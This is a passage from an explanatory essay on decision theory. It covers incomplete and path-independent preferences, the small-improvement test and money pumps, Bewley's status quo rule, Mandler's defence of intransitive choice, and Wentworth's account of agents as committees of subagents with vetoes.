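# Complete and path-independent preferences, and why an agent may keep the state it is in

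## What complete and path-independent preferences are, and what they exclude

Decision theory describes an agent by its preferences, and most of its standard results about rational agents assume that these preferences are complete and path-independent. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Path independence, which authors more often assume than state, means that the agent's preferences depend on the options it is comparing and not on how it reached its current state. With a few further conditions, these assumptions let a theorist treat the agent as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every state of the world and always chose the state with the higher number.

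Some fairly ordinary agents don't have complete and path-independent preferences. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, the attempt to say mathematically what an agent is, gives the example of an agent that won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. It keeps whichever of the two it has, but it will happily trade plain cheese for either, and either for a pizza with both toppings.

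### The definitions, on one pizza

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≿ Y, if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. The pizza agent, for example, strictly prefers pepperoni to plain cheese. An agent is indifferent between X and Y, written X ~ Y, if both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold. An agent that is indifferent between two identical mushroom pizzas would swap either for the other for free, but would strictly prefer whichever one came with a penny. If neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y.

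Preferences are complete when they have no gaps, meaning that for every X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both). The four pizzas make six pairs, and the agent clearly ranks five of them. The sixth, pepperoni and mushroom, looks like a gap, but it takes an argument to show that it isn't just indifference. An agent can still pick between two options when it has a gap between them, so the fact that it always ends up with a pizza doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

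Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. The pizza agent satisfies it, since it prefers both toppings to pepperoni, pepperoni to cheese, and both toppings to cheese. Acyclicity is weaker. It requires only that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start, so an agent that trades only for pizzas it strictly prefers never returns to one it gave up. Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but acyclic preferences aren't always transitive. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book on whether rational agents must obey these conditions, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Her preferences are acyclic but not transitive,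 because transitivity would require her to find one lump at least as good as three.

A utility function assigns each state a number u so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y.

That leaves path independence, which is the condition that one and the same relation ≿ applies wherever the agent happens to be. Two descriptions fit the pizza agent equally well. In one of them its preferences flip: holding pepperoni it prefers pepperoni, and holding mushroom it prefers mushroom. Its ranking is then complete at every moment but depends on what it was last given. In the other description the agent has a single unchanging ranking with a gap in it, together with a habit of staying put when it has no preference. Its ranking is then path-independent but incomplete. The refusals alone don't tell these descriptions apart, and this is why the two assumptions belong together: the pizza agent can satisfy either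 of them, but not both at once. (Economists also know a "path independence" due to Charles Plott, which concerns choosing from a large menu by way of smaller ones and is a different condition.)

### From a ranking to numbers

If there are finitely many states, we can turn a complete and transitive ranking into a utility function by counting. The utility of a state X, u(X), is the number of states that the agent ranks no higher than X, including X itself.

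Suppose first that X ≿ Y. Every Z on L(Y) satisfies Y ≿ Z, so X ≿ Z by transitivity, and Z is also on L(X). Therefore u(X) ≥ u(Y).

Now suppose that X ≿ Y does not hold. By completeness, Y ≿ X, so the previous step shows that everything on L(X) is also on L(Y). L(Y) also contains Y, since completeness gives Y ≿ Y, but L(X) does not, since we assumed that X ≿ Y fails. So L(Y) is strictly longer than L(X), and u(Y) > u(X). Together, the two halves of the proof show that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y.

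The last step depends on the lists being finite, because adding an entry makes a finite list longer but may not make an infinite one any bigger. The proof also assumes path independence, which is easy to miss because only the notation shows it, by giving each state a single list however the agent arrived there. If pepperoni had one list for an agent coming from cheese and another for an agent coming from mushroom, the count would give pepperoni two utilities.

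The converse also holds. Any two numbers can be compared, and "greater than or equal to" is transitive, so an agent with a utility function over its states must have complete and transitive preferences over them. Expected utility theory, in which the agent ranks gambles by their average utility, requires two further axioms in Gustafsson's presentation, independence and continuity.

Suppose we apply the count to the pizza agent anyway. Cheese gets 1. Pepperoni gets 2, for itself and cheese, and so does mushroom. The pizza with both toppings gets 4. Pepperoni and mushroom tie, which would mean the agent is indifferent between them. Now add two more states, pepperoni plus a penny and mushroom plus a penny. Pepperoni plus a penny ranks at least as high as itself, plain pepperoni and cheese, so it gets 3, while plain mushroom still has 2. By these numbers, the agent should trade its mushroom pizza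 for pepperoni and a penny. If it refuses, the numbers misrepresent its preferences, and the proof fails where it appeals to completeness. The agent does not rank pepperoni plus a penny at least as high as mushroom, but it doesn't follow that it ranks mushroom at least as high as pepperoni plus a penny.

As long as preferences are acyclic, we can still number the pizzas so that whenever the agent strictly prefers one to another, the preferred one has the higher number. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. One such numbering is cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, but cheese 0, mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and both toppings 3 works equally well. Each ordering is a completion of the agent's preferences, meaning a complete ranking that keeps the preferences it already has and fills in the missing one. Nothing about the agent favours one completion over the other. It would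 be a mistake to treat either as what the agent "really" prefers if, for example, the agent is a committee of a pepperoni lover and a mushroom lover who can each veto a change.

### The small-improvement test

Refusing both swaps doesn't yet show that the agent has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom. An exactly indifferent agent might also refuse them, out of laziness or for no reason at all. We can distinguish the two cases by adding a penny to the offer, because an indifferent agent would then prefer to swap, while an agent with a gap could still refuse.

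Suppose the agent has one complete and transitive ranking of toppings and accepts a free swap whenever it strictly prefers what is on offer. It refused pepperoni (P) while holding mushroom (M), so it does not strictly prefer pepperoni. It also refused mushroom while holding pepperoni, so it does not strictly prefer mushroom. Completeness then implies that it is indifferent, P ~ M. Suppose we add a penny to the pepperoni and call the result P+. The agent likes pennies, so P+ ≻ P. If M ≿ P+ held, then P ≿ M and transitivity would give P ≿ P+, which contradicts P+ ≻ P. Completeness therefore gives P+ ≻ M, and an agent holding mushroom should swap it for pepperoni plus a penny. By the same reasoning, an agent holding pepperoni should swap it for mushroom plus a penny.

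The pizza agent keeps whichever pizza it starts with, even when someone offers it a different one plus a penny. So it has no ranking of toppings that is complete, path-independent and transitive.

The two refusals of the penny would be enough to produce a contradiction without the others. Under a complete ranking, an agent that turns down P+ while holding M has M ≿ P+, and since P+ ≻ P, it strictly prefers mushroom to pepperoni. By the same reasoning, an agent that turns down mushroom plus a penny while holding pepperoni strictly prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and no single ranking contains both preferences. The argument needs path independence to combine a refusal made while holding mushroom with one made while holding pepperoni. An agent whose ranking changes with its holding can make both refusals without contradiction.

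This is the small-improvement test. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage anticipated it in a remark of 1954, and philosophers have since made it the best-known argument that preferences can be incomplete. A gap need only be insensitive to some improvements, and the agent might well give up mushroom for pepperoni plus a hundred dollars. Gustafsson makes insensitivity to at least some small changes part of what he means by a gap. Without this stipulation, every indifference of an agent that maximizes expected utility could be relabelled as a gap without changing the agent's behaviour. He also assumes, as a substantive claim about rational agents, that the insensitivity runs both ways. If the gap remains after some small change to the pepperoni, it should also remain after some small change to the mushroom.

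Using the test to argue against completeness also requires assuming transitivity, so someone determined to keep completeness can give up transitivity instead. The agent would then be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, and between mushroom and pepperoni plus a penny, but would still prefer pepperoni plus a penny to pepperoni alone. The coffee drinker's preferences about sugar follow the same pattern. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* makes this point and constructs a reverse argument that starts from completeness. The test therefore supports incomplete preferences only for someone with an independent reason to keep transitivity.

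This seems logically right. The refusals show that the agent's preferences can't meet all the conditions together, so a utility function over toppings is ruled out whichever condition we drop. Describing the pizza agent as having a gap is a choice to keep transitivity, which leaves its strict preferences orderly enough to protect it from the standard form of exploitation.

### Why cyclic preferences cost money and these don't

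People usually think something is wrong with an agent that lacks a utility function because others can take its money. The clearest case is an agent with cyclic preferences. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, in which a Mr. S. is choosing between academic jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because he would accept slightly less pay for the better title. For the same reason, he prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

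In Gustafsson's example, a dean exploits the candidate's preferences. The candidate holds the contract for the full professorship and pays $20 to exchange it for the assistant one. He pays another $20 to move to the associate one, and $20 more to return to the full professorship. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. Since his preferences haven't changed, the dean can repeat the trades. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent that prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion pays a penny to switch from mushroom to pineapple, then makes two free swaps, to onion and back to mushroom. It ends up with the pizza it started with and a penny less. A utility function would have to rank onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom and mushroom above onion, which no assignment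 of numbers can do, so this agent has no utility function either.

The payments depend on the preferences being strict. If an agent strictly prefers one contract to another, it should be willing to pay some sum, perhaps tiny, for the exchange. An agent whose strict preferences form a loop therefore pays at every step, and at the end of the loop it can start again.

As stated, the scheme works only on someone who considers just the current trade. Gustafsson shows that foresight blocks the simple version, in which the dean charges only for the last trade. The candidate knows all three offers in advance, so he sees that if he held the associate professorship, he would pay to get the full professorship back. Taking the second trade therefore amounts to accepting the full professorship minus a fee. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he makes the first trade, declines the second,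 and pays nothing.

But the dean can rearrange the offers. He first asks for a fee to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate one, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant one. The candidate would accept the last offer. Knowing this, he would accept the second, since he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one. So his choice at the start is between paying the fee and ending up as an associate professor. He prefers to be a full professor minus a small fee, so the same foresight that saved him before now leads him to pay for a contract he already had.

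Nobody can exploit the pizza agent this way. It only accepts trades for something it strictly prefers, and its strict preferences are transitive, so after any number of trades it prefers what it has to everything it held before. It therefore can't lose money on a round trip, which would require ending with a worse version of something it held earlier, such as a mushroom pizza minus a penny. Starting from cheese, it trades at most twice, first to a single topping and then to both. Asking for the fee at the start doesn't work either. An agent holding mushroom can foresee that it will turn down pepperoni and keep its mushroom pizza, so it has no reason to pay anyone not to offer the trade.

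Without the refusals, an agent with the same gap could trade pepperoni plus a penny for mushroom, then trade mushroom for plain pepperoni. It would end up a penny poorer without ever having acted against a preference.

### The comparison with a conservative field

Wentworth compares this to moving an electron through an electric field produced by fixed charges. Sometimes you push against the field and sometimes it pushes for you, but the net energy needed to get from one point to another is the same by every route. Physicists call such a field conservative. Equivalently, the net energy needed to go around any closed loop is zero. This makes it possible to pick a reference point and give every other point a single number, its potential, equal to the net energy needed to get there. If that energy depended on the route, there would be no potential.

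In the comparison, points are states of the world, small steps are trades, and the potential corresponds to utility. Cyclic preferences correspond to a field that swirls, so that someone could extract energy on every lap, as the dean extracts $60. Wentworth offered the comparison in reply to the worry that utility functions are an empty idea because anything can count as maximizing one. Most vector fields are not conservative, and having a utility function likewise strongly restricts behaviour.

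The comparison with a vector field is exact only for agents without gaps. In a vector field, reversing a step reverses its sign, so you recover on the way back whatever work you did on the way out. Suppose it takes fifty cents to persuade the pizza agent to give up mushroom for pepperoni. An agent with a fixed dollar value for each topping would then pay fifty cents to switch back. The pizza agent instead wants another fifty cents, so the round trip costs whoever is making the offers a dollar. This is more like friction than a swirling field. Friction also makes the work depend on the route and rules out a potential, but nobody can draw energy from it by going in circles. An agent can therefore lack a utility function without being vulnerable to a money pump, as the pizza agent does.

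### Four views of the refusals

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to make of such an agent. Some think it follows a sound rule for choice, which is to keep what you have unless you prefer something else. Wentworth originally proposed that the refusals are a sign of hidden state (internal variables that affect what the agent does but are not among the things anyone offers it) and of internal parties that can each block a change. Others think the refusals are a defect, because the agent passes up gains it could have had without giving anything up. One of the speakers in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes this objection, and Wentworth himself later argued with David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that such systems will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Still others think the gaps in the agent's preferences are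 proper and the rule of staying put is the mistake, since an agent with gaps should choose between whole plans rather than judge each trade against what it happens to hold.

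## The view that an agent without a preference should keep what it has

Economists defended the pizza agent's habit of keeping what it has decades before Wentworth described it, and their defence begins with a doubt about completeness. Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought the other axioms describe how people ought to choose, even though people break them too, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

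Aumann went on to rebuild expected utility theory without it. Under his conditions, we can still give every gamble a number, equal to the average of its outcomes' numbers, so that a strictly preferred gamble has the higher number. The reverse fails, because a gamble can have a higher number without the agent preferring it. This is Wentworth's "weak" utility function again, extended to gambles. (In 1964 Aumann published a correction under the same title, because one of his theorems was false as it stood. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of one of his assumptions.)

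Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, proposed a rule for what an agent should do when it has no preference.

### Preference as agreement among probabilities

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) starts from a distinction that Frank Knight drew in 1921. An outcome is risky if we know its probabilities, as with a fair die, and uncertain if we don't, as with a new kind of business. The distinction makes no difference in standard Bayesian theory, because the agent assigns a single probability to every outcome. If two managers with the same aims and information make different decisions, the theory implies that they have different probabilities and so should be willing to bet with each other. Bewley thought this was odd, because people often disagree about joint decisions but hardly ever bet on them.

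Bewley therefore dropped completeness. His agent has a set of probability distributions, Π, and compares gambles x and y using all of them:

x ≻ y exactly when E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

Here E_π[x] is the average utility of x under the distribution π. If x has higher average utility under some distributions and y has higher average utility under others, the agent has a preferential gap between x and y.

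He derives the set of distributions from conditions on preferences. He assumes that strict preference is transitive, that more is better, and that a small enough change doesn't overturn a strict preference. He also assumes independence, which means that mixing x and y in the same proportion with a third gamble doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. If a gamble is represented as a list of utilities, one for each state of the world, independence implies that the agent prefers x to y exactly when it prefers the difference, x − y, to nothing. So the set K of gambles that the agent prefers to nothing determines all its preferences.

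With two states, we can draw K as a wedge with its point at zero. It includes every gamble that pays something in one state and loses nothing in the other. Any straight line through zero that keeps the whole wedge on one side corresponds to a probability. If the wedge is a half-plane, there is only one such line, and the agent maximizes expected utility. A narrower wedge allows a range of lines, and therefore a range of probabilities. Adding completeness to Bewley's conditions is equivalent to requiring the wedge to be a half-plane.

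### A ticket that pays 100

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent's probabilities π for the event run from 0.4 to 0.6, and we can measure its utility in money. Buying the ticket at a price p gives an expected gain of 100π − p, which is positive for every π in the range only if p is below 40. Selling it at p gives an expected gain of p − 100π, which is positive for every π in the range only if p is above 60. At prices from 40 to 60, the agent has a preferential gap between the ticket and the money.

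This gap passes the small-improvement test. An agent without the ticket won't pay 50 for it, and still won't buy if the price drops to 49. An agent with a single probability of 0.5 is indifferent at 50 and buys at 49.

A gap is also different from caution. Bewley contrasts his theory with that of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose agent also has a set of probabilities but values each gamble by its lowest expected utility. This agent dislikes uncertainty, but its preferences are complete. The lowest value of the ticket is 40, so the agent gives up a ticket it holds for anything more than 40.

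| Agent | Pays for a ticket | Gives up a ticket it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability, 0.5 | below 50 | above 50 |
| Lowest value over 0.4 to 0.6 | below 40 | above 40 |
| Bewley's, 0.4 to 0.6 | below 40 | above 60 |

One could instead let the agent rank x at least as high as y whenever at least one of its probabilities supports doing so. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts this rule, which earlier authors studied, with Bewley's. The alternative rule makes preferences complete but not transitive. The agent would rank 45 at least as high as the ticket, and the ticket at least as high as 55, but it would not rank 45 at least as high as 55. So someone who wants to keep transitivity has a reason to choose Bewley's rule.

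### Staying put as a separate assumption

At a price of 50, the agent's preferences don't settle whether it should have the ticket or the money. Bewley adds the status quo rule, which he calls inertia. Under this assumption, the agent leaves its present position only for something it strictly prefers. He wrote that he hadn't found the assumption explicitly stated or defended anywhere, although statisticians who worked with sets of probabilities took it for granted.

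An agent that traded freely across a gap could lose money, like the pizza agent without its refusals. Suppose it sells its ticket for 45 and later buys it back for 55. Each trade has an expected gain between −15 and 5, depending on the probability, but the agent ends up with the same ticket and 10 less, whether or not the event occurs. An agent with the single probability 0.5 avoids this because it is indifferent only at a price of exactly 50, and it loses no money by selling and buying back at 50. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, makes the general point that an agent can end up with something worse by trading across gaps, but not by trading between options it is indifferent between.

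Inertia blocks the losing sequence at its first step, because the agent won't sell for 45. Bewley claims more generally that inertia prevents intransitive choices if the agent is choosing between gambles it will actually carry out, and if each offer comes as a surprise and becomes the new status quo once accepted. The agent's answers to hypothetical questions could still be highly intransitive, and some of its successive choices might be too if it foresees a series of offers. Even when it foresees the offers, nobody can use it as a money pump, because it follows an undominated plan, and a plan that leads back to the start with less money is worse than doing nothing.

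Bewley concedes that preferences no longer predict decisions. If we know the agent's probabilities, we can work out which choices are undominated and which are better than the status quo, but often several choices qualify. Two agents with the same preferences can make different choices, and then neither will want to switch to the other's. He admits that some would call this a defect, but suspects that real decisions are indeterminate in this way. The theory still has testable consequences, most of which come from inertia.

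Bewley also concedes that rationality doesn't require inertia, which he calls "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality." By a rational person he means someone who uses reason and the available information to further their interests as well as they can. Such a person's behaviour serves the preferences they have, but not everything they do has to reflect a preference. Bewley points out that if we define preference by choice, we have to conclude that people do what they want even when someone forces them with threats of violence. Similarly, an agent that keeps its ticket rather than take 50 need not think the ticket is better than 50. Bewley's argument therefore allows the pizza agent to keep what it has, but doesn't require it to.

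### When the status quo is a plan

The rule is easy to apply when someone holds a ticket and a stranger offers to buy it. But decision theorists usually imagine an agent choosing a plan for its whole life at the beginning, and then the status quo isn't obvious. Bewley's main answer is that the status quo is whatever the agent was already planning to do. If the agent receives an offer to which it had assigned probability zero, it changes its plan only if the new plan is better under every probability distribution it considers.

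Bewley also considers offers that the agent anticipates but can still identify as new when they arrive. Here the agent uses a new option only if, at that point, a plan using it is strictly better than the same plan without it. He proves that some undominated plan has this property if the new options are suitably independent of everything else in the agent's life. Without independence, there may be no undominated plan with this property.

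Bewley gives an example in which it is a mistake to leave unlikely offers out of the plan. A person borrows money to spend now and repays it from later income, which will be 3 in a bad state and 5 in a good one. The utility of spending x is log(1 + x) in each period, and the probability of the bad state lies between 1/6 and 1/3. There is a small chance that, before the state becomes known, someone will offer them insurance that pays 2 in the bad state for every 1 given up in the good state.

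If the borrower ignores this possibility, borrowing 2 is an undominated plan, which leaves 1 to spend later in the bad state and 3 in the good one. Suppose the insurance then becomes available. Buying a little is an improvement if the bad state has probability 1/3 but not if it has probability 1/6, so under inertia the borrower declines. But the borrower could have borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy a matching amount of insurance if anyone offered it. That plan is better at every probability in the range, however small the chance of an offer.

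Declining the insurance was consistent with the plan, but the plan was a mistake, and inertia can't fix a plan that left out something the agent should have considered. Bewley responds that nobody can plan for everything. He thinks the limit is imagination, so powerful computers wouldn't help. A sensible person makes approximate plans and abandons them only for an improvement, which also avoids constantly reconsidering them. He admits that once we allow for such limits, it becomes unclear what counts as rational. This makes inertia most plausible for offers the agent couldn't have foreseen, whereas an agent that foresees the offers protects itself by choosing a good plan.

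### Intransitive choices without losses

The economist Michael Mandler makes a stronger case for staying put. Economists had found much evidence that people tend to keep what they have, and behavioural economists usually explained it by letting preferences change with what a person owns. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several different people, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision left the person better or worse off. He proposes instead that a person's preferences stay the same but don't rank every pair of options, and that the person keeps what they have when their preferences don't rank it against the alternative.

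As with the pizza agent, we can describe this agent's preferences as either incomplete or path-dependent. Mandler describes them as incomplete and keeps path independence. His reason is practical, since a fixed set of preferences lets us ask whether someone's trades have served them well.

Mandler (2005) addresses the charge that such people choose inconsistently in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*. In the ticket example, an agent with 45 in cash declines to spend it on the ticket, and an agent with the ticket declines to exchange it for 50. Anyone would choose 50 over 45. If we read every choice as a preference, the agent prefers 50 to 45, 45 to the ticket, and the ticket to 50, which is a cycle.

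But if the agent receives offers one at a time, and its decisions don't affect which offers come next, no sequence of offers can exploit it. Like the pizza agent, it prefers its final holding to everything it held earlier. It also never ends up with something worse than an offer it refused. Suppose it refused Y while holding X, and later ended up with Z, which is either X or something it prefers to X. If it preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity it would have preferred Y to X, and it would have accepted Y. The agent doesn't need to remember its past trades, because comparing each offer with its present holding is enough.

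Bewley's claim that inertia prevents intransitive choices is compatible with Mandler's claim that it allows them. In the ticket example, the cycle appears only when we combine choices made from different starting points. Within a single run of surprise offers, the agent always moves from worse to better, so it never cycles.

The argument doesn't cover cases in which refusing one offer prevents a better one from being made. Critics of the rule point out that the agent then forgoes a gain. Mandler's defence concerns whether the agent hands over money for nothing, which is different from forgoing a gain.

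*The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of Mandler's book *Economics without Preferences* (2025), extends the argument to several well-known findings. One is that people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The ticket agent does this too, with a selling price above 60 and a buying price below 40. Mandler concludes that such behaviour is a consequence of rationality and not a violation of it. This seems too quick if it means that every such price difference comes from a gap, because other causes can produce the same difference. His argument does establish that the difference alone doesn't show a mistake.

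### Choosing from a menu

So far the agent has faced one offer at a time. If more than one available option beats the status quo, it needs some way to choose among them. In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) place conditions on what an agent picks and work back to the preferences that would explain it. Their theory includes the standard one as a special case.

They write a choice problem as (A, x), where A is the menu and x is the option in A that is the status quo. They write (A, ◇) for a problem with no status quo. One of their central axioms is that if the agent picks y from A when x is the status quo, it keeps y when choosing from A with y as the status quo.

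An agent that satisfies their axioms behaves as if it scored every option on several criteria. It leaves the status quo only for an option that does at least as well on every criterion and better on one. If several options qualify, it takes the one with the highest overall score, which rises with the score on each criterion. When there is no status quo, it chooses by overall score alone. With just one criterion, the status quo never matters, and the agent is an ordinary utility maximizer.

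Chambers and Melkonyan (2018) borrow the notation in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* for a version without an overall score. Let c(A, x) be the set of options the agent may choose from A when it already has x. If the agent strictly prefers nothing in A to x, then c(A, x) contains only x. Otherwise, c(A, x) contains every option in A that the agent strictly prefers to x, provided it strictly prefers nothing else in A to that option. This combines Bewley's inertia with maximality, the rule that an agent may choose any option as long as it prefers no other option to it.

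Suppose the ticket agent has 35 in cash and can exchange it for either the ticket or 45. It prefers both to 35, since the ticket is worth at least 40 at every probability. It has a preference gap between the ticket and 45, so Chambers and Melkonyan's formula allows either. Under Masatlioglu and Ok's model, the agent must choose the one with the higher overall score. If that score averages the ticket's lowest and highest values, the ticket scores 50 and the agent takes it. Under either model, the agent then keeps what it chose.

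Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, describe an agent more conservative than Bewley's. It leaves the status quo only if the new option's worst expected utility is higher than the old option's best. Bewley's agent would exchange its ticket for an identical ticket plus 1, because the exchange leaves it better off whatever happens. The more conservative agent would refuse, because the lowest value of the new package, 41, is below the highest value of its old ticket, 60. It would need a bonus of more than 20 to accept. This rule is hard to defend as advice, but it may describe people who can't trace how each option turns out in each state. Echenique and colleagues use it to explain why people in auctions and other experiments sometimes miss options that are clearly better.

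### What happens in markets

Gaps in preferences, combined with inertia, can stop people from trading. Two of Bewley's agents will bet on an event only if the highest probability one assigns to it is below the lowest probability the other assigns. Our agent could sell its ticket to someone whose probabilities run from 0.7 to 0.8, at a price between 60 and 70. It could not agree on a price with someone whose probabilities run from 0.5 to 0.7, even though that person is more optimistic overall. By contrast, agents with single probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 would bet with each other.

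Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon studied markets of such agents in 2005. Chambers and Melkonyan report that Rigotti and Shannon found that agents with identical preferences but different holdings may not trade, and that preferences and holdings may not determine a single equilibrium price.

Two farmers can illustrate both results. One will earn 60 if the season is wet and 80 if it is dry, and the other will earn 80 if it is wet and 60 if it is dry. Each farmer's utility is the logarithm of income. If both give a wet season the single probability 0.5, they will insure each other, since each can give up income in a good season for income in a bad one. Suppose instead that each uses a range of probabilities for a wet season, from 0.35 to 0.65. The first farmer will give up at most about 0.72 units of dry-season income for one unit of wet-season income, and the second wants at least 1.39 units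 for it. They don't trade, and any price between those two figures is an equilibrium. The outcome is still efficient in the economists' sense, because there is no trade that both would prefer to what they have.

Bewley hoped this would explain features of real markets, including the absence of many kinds of insurance. He had come to the theory after failing to explain rigid wages by other means.

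Chambers and Melkonyan show that the absence of betting depends on where the status quo comes from. In the earlier models, each agent starts with a fixed income in each state. But a farmer can choose how much to invest in irrigation, which partly determines how income varies with the weather. If preferences are incomplete, many of these choices are undominated, and two identical farmers may make different ones.

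Suppose each farmer can choose any combination of wet-season income w and dry-season income d with w² + d² = 100². The first chooses 60 and 80, the second chooses 80 and 60, and with the probabilities above both choices are undominated. Now suppose both switch to producing about 70.7 in either season and bet 10 on the weather. The first pays the second if it is wet, and the second pays the first if it is dry. The first then has 60.7 in a wet season and 80.7 in a dry one, and the second has the reverse. Each has 0.7 more than before whatever the weather, so both accept under the status quo rule. Chambers and Melkonyan show more generally that agents with the same tastes and opportunities can potentially gain from betting, for nearly all the starting points they might have chosen.

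### What counts as the status quo

The obvious objection is that the rule makes the agent's choice depend on something that may be arbitrary. Suppose the agent wins a prize and can collect either a ticket or 50 in cash, and has no preference between them. It takes the ticket if the organisers describe the prize as a ticket that winners may exchange for cash, but takes the cash if they describe it as cash that winners may spend on a ticket. The options are the same in both cases, so it seems strange that a rational agent's choice should depend on the wording.

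The order of offers can matter in the same way. In *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2019) analyses a decision-maker who goes through a list, compares each candidate with the current choice, and keeps the current choice if the two are incomparable. If the list consists of the ticket and 50, the decision-maker ends up with whichever comes first. Whoever writes the list therefore has some influence over the result, but by the argument about sequences of offers, the final choice is never worse than anything else on the list.

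Bewley asks what the status quo would be for someone choosing a plan at the beginning of life, and why that person should consider only plans they prefer to it. He says it would be just as rational to choose a plan that is incomparable with the starting point. Treating planned behaviour as the status quo helps once there is a plan, but it doesn't explain how the agent chooses the first one. Chambers and Melkonyan take the starting point from the agent's opportunities. This leaves many possible starting points, and the agents in their model settle on one without anticipating later trades.

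The status quo rule gives no answer for an agent that holds neither option and has no plan, and arguably it doesn't need to. If the agent chooses only once between the ticket and 50, either choice is fine. Mandler (2009) notes that one-off choices can't reveal any difference between a gap and indifference. Losses come from a series of choices, and after the first one the agent has a status quo to protect. Masatlioglu and Ok's overall score also covers this case, but it does so by giving the agent a complete ranking to use whenever it has no status quo.

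*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) offers a more general reply. It separates the theory of what an agent prefers from implementation theory, its name for the theory of how the agent should act on those preferences. Keeping the status quo is one way to act on incomplete preferences. Another is to choose arbitrarily but coherently. The ticket agent could, for example, settle on a probability of 0.5 and stick to it, buying below 50 and selling above. It would always have an answer, whatever it started with, and nobody could pump money out of it. In *Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to his book, Mandler calls keeping the status quo the most obvious way to avoid the dangers of arbitrary choice, but he also mentions choosing the safest option.

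Avoiding losses can't be the whole reason for an agent to keep what it has, since an agent with an arbitrary but consistent threshold avoids them too. But the agent that settled on 0.5 will sell its ticket for 51 even though it doesn't prefer 51 to the ticket, while an agent following the status quo rule trades only for something it prefers to what it has.

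## The view that refusals come from hidden state and internal vetoes

The status quo rule specifies what an agent should do when it has no preference, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have gaps in its preferences. Wentworth offered an explanation in 2019, in response to arguments that a system either maximizes a utility function or throws away resources. He thought these arguments overlooked systems like the pizza agent. He argued that an agent that refuses both swaps behaves exactly like a group in which each member wants something definite and can block a change. He also argued that anything whose history can alter its internal state, such as a financial market, will tend to behave this way.

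### Two rankings for four pizzas

We can draw the pizza agent's preferences as four points joined by arrows. Arrows run from cheese to mushroom and to pepperoni, and from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. The agent prefers one pizza to another if we can reach the first from the second by following arrows, so it prefers both toppings to cheese even though no single arrow joins them. We can't follow arrows from mushroom to pepperoni or from pepperoni to mushroom.

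Suppose two people each rank all four pizzas. The pepperoni lover ranks them, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both. The mushroom lover ranks them as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. They agree that any topping is better than plain cheese and that two toppings are better than one, which gives the pizza agent's five preferences. They disagree only about mushroom and pepperoni. If they share a pizza and swap it only when neither objects, they accept and refuse the same trades as the pizza agent. Adding a penny to an offer doesn't change this as long as each of them cares more about the topping. If they hold mushroom and someone offers pepperoni plus a penny, the mushroom lover objects.

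These are the same two completions we could choose between when numbering the pizzas, but the committee doesn't have to choose because it contains both.

Wentworth's own committee is even simpler, with one member who cares only about whether the pizza has pepperoni and another who cares only about whether it has mushrooms. This committee makes the same trades, as long as a member who neither gains nor loses from a change allows it.

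### Why a committee always exists

The same construction works for any finite set of states, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycles. In the simple case where the agent is never indifferent between two different states, the committee has one member for each completion of the agent's preferences.

If the agent prefers X to Y, then so does every completion, and no member objects to moving from Y to X. If the agent has a gap between X and Y, we need to show that some member objects to each move. We can add an arrow from Y to X to the graph without creating a cycle, because a cycle would need an existing route from X to Y, and the agent would then have preferred Y to X. We can put the points of any graph without cycles in a line so that every arrow points forward. This line is a completion that ranks X above Y, so the member with that ranking vetoes a move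 from X to Y. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives a member who vetoes the move from Y to X.

If a committee accepts a series of changes, each of which benefits some member and harms none, it can't return to where it began, because some member would then have to be better off than before in the same state. This means nobody can pump money out of the committee.

We usually need far fewer members than one per completion. The minimum is the order dimension of the preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings that all agree on exactly those preferences. A complete ranking has order dimension 1, and the pizza agent's preferences have order dimension 2. If there are infinitely many states, the order dimension can be infinite.

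### Splitting states

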